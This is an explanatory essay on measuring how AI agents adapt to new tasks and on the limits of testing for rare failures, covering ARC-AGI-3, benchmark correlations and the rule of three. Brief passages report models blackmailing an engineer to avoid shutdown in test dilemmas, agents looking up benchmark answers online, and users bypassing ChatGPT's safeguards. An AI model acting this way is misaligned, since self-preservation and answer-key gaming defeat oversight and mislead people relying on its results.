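François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave the best-known argument for measuring adaptation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it. They can build their own knowledge of the task into the program, as Deep Blue's programmers did with chess, or they can train the system on so many cases that few situations in the test are really new. Chollet proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A simplified version of his formula is:

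intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

Generalisation difficulty is how much the test requires beyond what the training cases show. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system started with, and experience is how much information it took in while learning.

Suppose two agents reach 90% on expense claims, one after 400 claims and the other after 40, and each started with knowledge worth 100 claims. Adding prior knowledge to experience gives denominators of 500 and 140, so the faster learner scores about 3.6 times as high. But if the faster learner's developers had secretly given it knowledge worth 460 claims, the two would tie. The result depends heavily on prior knowledge, which is very hard to measure in a model trained on a large part of the internet. Chollet defines these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, which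 can't be computed exactly, so his formula is more useful for designing tests than for computing scores.

Chollet's measure also averages over a range of tasks that somebody has to specify, so it still needs M. A law firm whose agent shortens leases well has no reason to care whether the developers trained it on a million leases, until the firm asks for something the developers never prepared the agent for.

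### New to the system or new to its makers

When the depot's engineers test their camera on fresh photographs, the parcels are new to the camera but not really to the engineers, who used their knowledge of what parcels look like to build it. Chollet calls success in such a test *system-centric generalisation*. He uses *developer-aware generalisation* for success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered, such as the farewell lunch.

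Tests on new tasks are easy to spoil. In *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, Xu and Ren (2022) describe a "trap of developers' experience". Once developers have used a problem to debug their system, they know the problem, and the system's later success on it may come more from their insight than from its own.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, tried to measure this effect. It hired researchers to write *harnesses*, the software that feeds a model its inputs and keeps its records, for three small video games. It then ran the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself on a variant of one game and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that gains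 from a specially built harness don't carry over to unseen games. That is a little too strong, because the variant wasn't one of the original three games either, so the harness evidently helped on some unfamiliar games but not on others.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Those games belong to ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's third benchmark. The first two used static puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats the first two benchmarks as tests of adapting from one task to another, and ARC-AGI-3 as a test of adapting within a task as evidence comes in.

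An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go". They relied instead on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can block one another. This avoids the need to measure prior knowledge, because a player who has read more has little advantage.

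Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a fairly good human needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, then

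level score = (h / a)²

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human. Later levels count for more. Take a game with five levels and a human baseline of 20 actions on each. A system that finishes the first four levels in 20, 20, 40 and 25 actions earns level scores of 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.64, and gets 0 for the fifth. With weights of 1 to 5, its total is 6.31 out of 15, or 42%, although it finished four levels out of five.

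The foundation stops a system once it has used about five times as many actions as a typical human on a level, so any finished level earns at least roughly 4%. A total below 1% therefore means the model finished few levels, not just that it used too many actions.

### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%. Scores then rose very quickly.

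| Model | Month, 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | |

The figure for Fable is from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives 81.2% in an account of results from December. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% on an adapted one.

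ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. On the adapted setup, it stayed between 98% and 100% at all four effort levels from medium to maximum. The model seems to have been good at working out the rules but worse at retaining them through its notes.

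In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the 99.9% score to the adapted setup. This is right about the last 37 points, and anyone who quotes either score should say which setup produced it. But the adapted setup can't explain the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, which was measured on the standard setup. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, but a company that wants to know how an agent will do in its own office should look at results from the setup it will use. That setup is unlikely to discard the agent's reasoning after every step, as the standard one does.

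The rise is also some evidence that the models can handle new tasks, though weaker evidence than it appears. ARC Prize tested the models on 55 games that it doesn't publish, so memorised solutions probably don't explain the rise. Testing a company's model does carry a small risk of leaks, because ARC Prize has to send the games to the company's servers. But the format had been public since a preview in July 2025, so developers could have generated thousands of similar games and trained on those. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

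Nothing comparable has come out about GPT-6 Astra, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether OpenAI trained it on similar games. The scores do show that current models can work out the rules and goal of a game they have never seen. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said the key question was how robust this capability is.

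Preparation for the format clearly helps. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system for the foundation's contest around a free model that runs without internet access. The system tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and writes confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training its weights on the test games. The system adapts to each game, but Frieder had worked out beforehand how a player should adapt to games of this kind.

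### Changing the rules during a test

An ARC-AGI-3 player knows when a new game has started, but an office's finance department might change its approval rules without telling the agent that works there. In 2019, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme to study unannounced changes of this sort, called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON).

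A SAIL-ON trial was a long series of rounds in a familiar setting, such as Monopoly, a world based on Minecraft, or balancing a pole on a moving cart. The first rounds followed the normal rules, then a rule changed without announcement and stayed changed. Evaluators scored whether the agent noticed, how many rounds that took and how far its performance recovered. In some trials they told the agent that something had changed, but not what, so they could tell whether poor performance came from not noticing the change or from not adapting to it. The teams that invented the changes were separate from the teams that built the agents, so the changes were new to the agents' developers.

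One team's agent for the pole and cart predicted how the pole should move and treated a mismatch as a sign that the world had changed. It then searched for an adjustment to its model, such as stronger gravity or a longer pole, that would account for the mismatch. It recovered much faster than agents that had to relearn by trial and error. But its developers had done some of the adapting themselves by choosing which quantities it could adjust, and a change outside that list would have left it stuck.

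An evaluator could run the same kind of trial on the office agent by changing an approval limit halfway through a month of simulated invoices. The evaluator would need daily scores, because the monthly average would not show whether the agent had adapted. Suppose two agents both score 95% for the first two weeks. After the change, one scores 55% for the remaining two weeks, while the other scores 25% for a week and then 85% for the last week. Both average 75% for the month, but only the second adapted.

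### Moving one agent between environments

*Ready For General Agents?*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, argues that evaluators still can't properly measure how agents adapt to unfamiliar settings. The post sorts existing tests into levels and finds the last one missing:

| Level | What an evaluator can compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models answering text questions that need skills such as planning | GSM8K |
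| 2 | Agents in one interactive setting | WebArena |
| 3 | Different models inside ready-made agents, on several benchmarks | HAL |
| 4 | Different agents in many settings, if all use one interface | BrowserGym |
| 5 | Any agent in any setting, through its own interface | None |

The obstacle to testing agents on new tasks is mostly practical. A customer-service benchmark requires the agent to chat with a customer, while a web benchmark requires it to click and scroll. An agent built for one can't take the other test until a researcher rewrites part of the agent. The score then partly reflects how well the researcher adapted it.

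As a remedy, *Ready For General Agents?* proposes a shared layer that describes each task, the possible actions and the available information, but lets each agent connect in its own way. It also recommends that environments give no hints about strategy and that evaluators measure how efficiently an agent discovers what it needs to know. Evaluators should report the effects of the model, the agent's design, the interface and the environment separately, given the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores.

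ARC-AGI-3 measures adaptation within one family of games, so the claim that nobody can measure it is too sweeping. A shared layer would make it easier to move an agent between environments, but it would not make any of those environments new to the agent. If developers had trained an agent on all of them, it could pass at level 5 and still fail in the first unfamiliar office.

### When the format stops being new

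The main objection to novelty tests is that a published test does not stay new. Developers study it, practise on imitations and build tools for it, so a good score eventually shows how well they prepared. In the ARC Prize contest, the winning score on the second set of puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The designers also choose the tasks, so they decide which kind of novelty the test measures.

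Hidden tests are a partial answer. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the foundation made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public set. It also checked the games for similarity. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. For example, if each game took 200 lines to solve separately, a joint solution of 200 lines or fewer would count against the pair. This check keeps the games from repeating one another, but every private game still has the same grid and controls as the public ones.

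Xu and Ren propose having a computer generate whole worlds, each with its own randomly chosen laws, such as how objects attract or repel one another. Some of the laws would keep changing during the test. Developers could inspect everything afterwards, because the next world would work differently. They could also train on thousands of generated worlds, which Xu and Ren accept because they intend the real world to resemble one the generator could produce. This intended resemblance is the weakest part of the proposal. Xu and Ren described the concept but left others to build it, and there is no evidence that coping with random physics prepares an agent for office work.

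The last option is to keep replacing the test. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. This works, but it is expensive. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a small game studio and paid 486 people to try 414 candidate games, yet the test separated leading models from people for less than six months. Scores on different versions also aren't comparable, so it is hard to tell from a series of new tests how much a system has improved.

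None of these replies addresses the designers' choice to use novel tasks. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out language and culture, which make up almost all of the farewell lunch task. The player has to discover a goal that is fixed inside the game, whereas the colleague's friends may not know what they want until they see a plan. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model with the perfect score solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, partly based on other users' comments, but a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is no reason to doubt it.

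A company can better approximate the new tasks its agent will face by asking its own staff to write some. Suppose 50 employees, picked at random, each write a request unlike anything in the agent's tests, and the agent handles 40 of them well. Its estimated score on untested tasks, U, is then 80%, with a margin of about 11 points. If untested tasks make up 30% of use and the agent scores 95% on the rest, its overall performance is between about 87% and 94%. Without the staff's requests, the possible range was 66.5% to 96.5%. The estimate assumes that the requests people invent for a test resemble the ones they will later make in real use. Somebody also has to judge whether the agent did well, and the company would need new requests for the next version because these 50 would already have been used.

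## Whether results on tested tasks carry over to untested ones

A company that tests its agent on 50 unusual requests from its staff gets a rough estimate of how well the agent handles untested work. Most evaluators have no such estimate and have to assume one. Researchers have studied whether results carry over by analyzing the scores of hundreds of models, moving agents from one setting to another, testing models on near-copies of easy questions, and running training experiments.

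### Models that do well on one test do well on others

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of mathematics, history, common sense and other subjects. Scores on all 66 pairs of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they show no tendency to do so. People's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

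*Factor analysis* condenses a table like this. It looks for one hidden number per model which, multiplied by a fixed weight for each test, reproduces as much as possible of the differences between models. *Principal component analysis* does a similar job with weighted sums of the scores. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

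(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

Four tests that correlate at 0.9 give 92.5%, so one number per model would replace four with little loss.

Ilić and Gignac's general factor accounts for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI used a more varied collection of benchmarks that includes video and computer use, and the first component accounts for about half of the variation.

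The number of factors a study finds depends on which tests it includes. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The third came largely from tests of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, which the other studies mostly left out.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 scores come from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and a model that is good at its ethics questions is likely to be good at its health questions too. None of the 12 tests involves spatial reasoning. A separate analysis by Epoch AI is more informative because it sorts benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This small drop is good evidence that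 a model's rank among other models carries over from one subject to another.

### Why the scores move together

Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that models aren't independent of one another, because companies design each one to improve on the last, train them on overlapping text and aim for known benchmarks. Epoch AI makes a related point about its own figures. A 2019 model will score lower than a 2025 model on almost any test, so a table that includes both will show high correlations between tests even if the tests have little in common.

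Krakauer also split the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks within each period. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release reasoning models. Models may be becoming more specialised, but the evidence is weak because the last period contains only four models. Four points can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even in random data.

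Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. In the deep world, the office agent would get better at planning a farewell lunch as a side effect of getting better at mathematics, while in the contingent world someone would have to train it on something similar.

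Epoch AI sees what it calls weak evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which is much weaker than the first and only borderline significant. Anthropic's Claude models are at one end of this component. They are good at tasks for agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that work evidently didn't produce a matching improvement in mathematics.

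### High correlations and bad forecasts

Factor studies compare models with one another, so even a very high correlation may not help an office manager predict how one agent will do on one new kind of work. Suppose five agents take a broad test and later handle two kinds of request that the test left out. The figures are invented.

| Agent | Released | Broad test | Planning a trip | Settling a complaint |
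|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 2024 | 40% | 35% | 10% |
| C | 2025 | 60% | 40% | 15% |
| D | 2026 | 84% | 75% | 21% |
| E | 2026 | 92% | 55% | 23% |

Scores on trips correlate with scores on the broad test at 0.91. Scores on complaints correlate with them at exactly 1, because each agent's complaints score is a quarter of its test score. One component accounts for 96% of the variation in the three columns, more than in any of the studies above. Yet nobody who knew only that agent E had scored 92% on the test could have predicted its scores of 55% on trips and 23% on complaints.

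Correlation doesn't measure how high the scores are, so it stays perfect even when every agent handles complaints badly. It also depends heavily on the older agents. But a buyer in 2026 will be choosing between D and E, and the one with the better test score is worse at planning trips.

Real scores can behave like this too. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many languages, separates a model's overall level from its ups and downs on particular benchmarks. On tests of language understanding, the models' overall levels differed by about 15 percentage points, and a model that was strong on one benchmark tended to be strong on another. On another group of tests, a typical model was only about 6 points above or below average overall, but its result on a particular benchmark was typically a further 12 points off in one direction or the other. If nothing else varied, scores on two benchmarks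 in that group would correlate across models at

6² / (6² + 12²) = 0.2

so a model's lead on one benchmark would say little about its position on the next. ADeLe's predictors, which forecast one model's answer to one question, also did noticeably worse on benchmarks they hadn't seen.

### Agents in unfamiliar settings

An agent consists of a model and the program around it, and one may carry over to untested tasks better than the other. *Ready For General Agents?* compares small general programs with large specialised ones. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, a general program of 131 lines solved 65% and a specialised one of 4,161 lines solved 67%, both using Claude 4 Sonnet. On a benchmark of scientific research, a general program scored 44% and a specialised system with more than 13,000 lines scored 53%. That comparison is harder to interpret because the general program ran on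 GPT-5 and the specialised system on a mixture of other models.

Bandel and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison, which *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes as the closest precedent for its own work. They ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, connecting each agent to each benchmark through an adapter without customising how the agent solved the tasks. They concluded that general agents did about as well as specialised ones.

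This suggests that the makers of an office agent needn't write a separate program for every kind of request. It's weaker evidence about unfamiliar work, because software repair was hardly new to the model inside the 131-line program, even though nobody had written the program for that purpose alone.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, kept the tasks the same and changed what surrounded them. Their test, General AgentBench, has 496 tasks from seven benchmarks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. In one condition the agents had only the tools for the kind of task at hand. In the other they had the tools for every kind at once and had to work out which ones to use, as an office agent does. All ten models did worse on average. These are six of them:

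| Model | Relevant tools only | All tools together | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 47.1 | −23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 | −7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 | 39.1 | −16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 32.4 | −27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 30.5 | −31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 | −10% |

The top three models finished in the same order both times, and the rank correlation across all ten was 0.73. The first results would have been enough to pick the best model, but they overstated how well GPT-5 would do the second time. Its score fell almost 14 points from 60.9, and its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 shrank from 12.5 points to 2.1.

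A single correction for having too many tools wouldn't have fixed the forecast either, because the models responded differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61% to 24% on the reasoning tasks, while GPT-5 stayed at 64%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 16% to 23% on one search benchmark. Li and colleagues attribute such gains to agents using tools from other domains to find information. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may handle a long list of tools better. But the scores moved a lot even though the study changed much less than a new task would.

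### Near-copies of easy questions

Results should carry over most easily between questions that are almost the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

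The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 85.8%.

Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in 16 counts as failure, but its size depends on whether the errors are random or consistent. The top five models had an average error rate of about 3.1%. If the errors were random, such a model would get all 16 answers right only 0.969¹⁶, or 60%, of the time. If it instead got each question either always right or always wrong, and the questions it got wrong were scattered randomly over the families, the figure would be 0.969⁴, or 88%. The actual result is much closer to 88%, so the best models mostly fail the same questions every time, which should make their failures easier to predict.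 Among all 18 models, unreliable answers and consistent failures contributed about equally to the shortfall.

But failing one question was a poor predictor of failing the other three in its family. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed any question, it failed only one of the four and got the other three right on every try. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if the questions in a family were unrelated.

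The overall success rate did carry over. For these 12 models, the share of questions answered correctly on all four attempts differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between originals and variants. An evaluator who had tested only the originals could have forecast the success rate on the variants quite well, but would have had very little idea which variants the models would get wrong.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. That selection may also have exaggerated the differences within families, since the researchers were looking for odd, isolated failures.

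Larger changes in question type made a bigger difference. Claude Fable 5.1's rate for whole families was 46 points lower on questions with pictures than on text-only questions. Improvements on one type of question didn't always carry over to others. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its rate rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision questions.

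### Other models' failures and people's guesses

When one model fails a question, that can be a useful warning that others will fail it too. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' answers with people's in published psychology experiments, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to do well and badly on the same experiments, with some notable exceptions. The operator of an office agent could therefore start testing a new model on the requests that the old one failed. This doesn't help with requests that no model has received.

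Judging an untried task by how hard it looks would have misled people in *Humanity's First Exam*. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so the types that people found easier tended to be harder for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and models had unusual trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. Even among the final questions, models did slightly worse on those all four human testers had solved (89%) than on those only three had (93%). The human sample is small and each person had one attempt, but a strong positive relationship would probably have shown up anyway.

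An agent's uneven abilities affect which tasks people give it as well as how well it does them. An employee who has watched it work through a difficult contract may trust it to count the chairs on a floor plan, even though it may be worse at counting. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answers to judge what else it can do. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the tasks people choose to give it, because its strengths aren't where people expect them. The models they studied are now old, but the newer results on counting and deduction suggest that this mismatch remains.

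### How the model came by its score

Two models with the same test score may differ in how well that score carries over to untested tasks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a test of behaviour built on fictional ethical dilemmas. In earlier tests of this kind, models from several companies had sometimes done things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained older Claude models in several ways and compared the effects.

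Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though in the test the model faces the dilemma itself rather than advising someone. So some training carries over to quite different situations, but an evaluator who sees only the test score can't tell which kind of training produced it. The experiments covered one company's models and tested their tendencies, not their skills. The same problem can easily arise with skills, though, when a developer trains on questions that resemble a benchmark.

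Agents can also raise their scores in ways that would be useless at work. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used language models to search the records from several of the benchmarks for odd behaviour. Some agents had searched the internet for the benchmark and looked up the answers. The researchers also threw out all the results from one customer-service agent because its program contained leaked test data. An office agent that passes a test by finding the answer key has shown some skill at searching, but not that it can do a task with no answer key, such as organising a farewell lunch.

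Psychologists discuss such problems in terms of *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Burden distinguishes this from *predictive validity*, how well the measurement forecasts later results, and *external validity*, whether the conclusions hold outside the test conditions. In his example, a dog scores zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read, however intelligent it is, even if the test works well for people.

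In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers define the ability they want to measure, choose the tasks and score the answers, and concluded that these weaknesses undermine many of the claims based on the scores. A benchmark's name is therefore poor evidence of what it measures, though a review like this can't show that any particular score fails to carry over. If a test of "planning" consists of rearranging coloured blocks, an office manager may learn very little from an accurate high score about how well the system would plan lunches.

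### Forecasting one task and forecasting an average

A forecast for many untested tasks together can be much more accurate than a forecast for any one of them. Suppose the office agent scores 80% on tested tasks and the untested share u is 30%. Suppose also that its score on each new kind of task typically differs from 80% by 12 points in either direction, the figure from *DEPART*.

If all the untested work is of one kind, the forecast of the agent's score on it could easily be off by 24 points, and its overall performance Φ is uncertain by about 7 points either way. If the untested work consists of ten equally common kinds and their differences are independent, the differences partly cancel. The typical difference for the average of the ten is then 12/√10, or 3.8 points, and Φ is uncertain by only about 2 points. The company would have a useful forecast of the agent's overall success rate,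 but would still know almost nothing about how well it does a particular untested task, such as organising a farewell lunch.

The differences cancel only if new tasks are about as likely to suit the agent as to cause it trouble. They may not be, because evaluators prefer tasks with answers they can check, which are also the easiest tasks to train models on. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This gap is hard to measure because open-ended tasks have no agreed scoring rule. But if the gap is real, untested tasks include a disproportionate number that agents are bad at.

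If the agent does 15 points worse on all ten kinds of new work, Φ is 4.5 points below the forecast, and spreading the untested work over more kinds of task doesn't reduce the error. If the gap between tested and untested work also widens over time, a company that measured it at 10 points with last year's agent couldn't safely subtract 10 points from this year's test score.

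## Rare failures and the case for evidence beyond testing

A company may be able to forecast its office agent's overall success rate to within a few percentage points. That forecast helps little with a failure that occurs once in a million requests, such as deleting the customer database, because such a failure barely changes the average. The rarer the failure, the more tests it takes to detect, and no number of tests without a failure can prove that the failure rate is zero.

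### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a share p of requests, and a tester draws n requests independently from actual use. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

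p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. Drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of side effects that didn't appear in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes.

After 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is 0.03%. At a million requests a day, that still allows 300 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. An agent that fails once in 100,000 requests would complete the same test without a failure about 90% of the time, then fail ten times a day in use.

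The tester needs 3 million clean results to bring the limit down to one failure a day. At a minute each, checking them would take one person about 28 years of full-time work.

### Miles without a death

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a company would have to drive its driverless cars about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

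Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death, and one exactly as safe would have a 5% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated that a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before its rate could be estimated to within 20%, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. That precision requires about 96 deaths, so a safer fleet would have to drive even further.

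Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to assess injury risk. Waymo's taxis have now driven nearly 275 million miles, but in public service and across many software releases, so their record couldn't have informed the decision to put them on the road.

### Software that must almost never fail

The usual requirement for critical systems on civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

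In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. They calculated that testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. If the tester started with no opinion about the system, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

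t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. A tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Someone with a strong prior belief in the system could be confident much sooner, but almost all of that confidence would come from the prior belief.

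Extremely reliable software does exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. They claim that nobody can know a complex program is this reliable until people have used it for a very long time.

### Debugging, faster tests and backup copies

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so a program should be more reliable at the end of testing than its full record suggests. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the airliner standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the common faults early, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini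 cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument and accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. They added that they had never claimed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But in a very long test, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. Suppose an automatic marker wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000. If the agent really fails once in 200,000 requests, the marker will raise about 20 false alarms for every real failure. People can check the flagged answers and dismiss the false alarms, but they won't see the failures that the marker misses.

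Engineers also use backup programs. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority, at least two must fail on the same input to cause harm. If their failures are independent, this happens on about three inputs in a trillion. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

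The same problem affects companies that use several AI models to check one another. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of 18 models failed the same spatial puzzle, which is a good reason not to multiply the models' failure rates together.

### Why general-purpose systems are harder

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and come from actual use. Tests of an office agent often meet neither condition. If a tester makes 10,000 requests by changing the names and dates in 100 templates, and the agent handles every version of a template alike, there are only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.03%.

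Untested tasks do more damage. With an untested share u, the upper limit becomes

(1 − u) · 3/n + u

If the untested share u is 0.1% and 10,000 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.13%, or 1,300 failures a day at a million requests a day. More tests of the same kinds can't bring that limit below 1,000 a day, because they don't cover the untested share. An untested share this small has little effect on an average, but it accounts for most of the limit on rare failures.

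Some users also look for failures on purpose. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A random sample of ordinary requests would be a poor guide to how often determined attackers succeed.

A developer can make tests more like actual use by replaying past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write a new one. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, then checked the predictions after release. Over several releases, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

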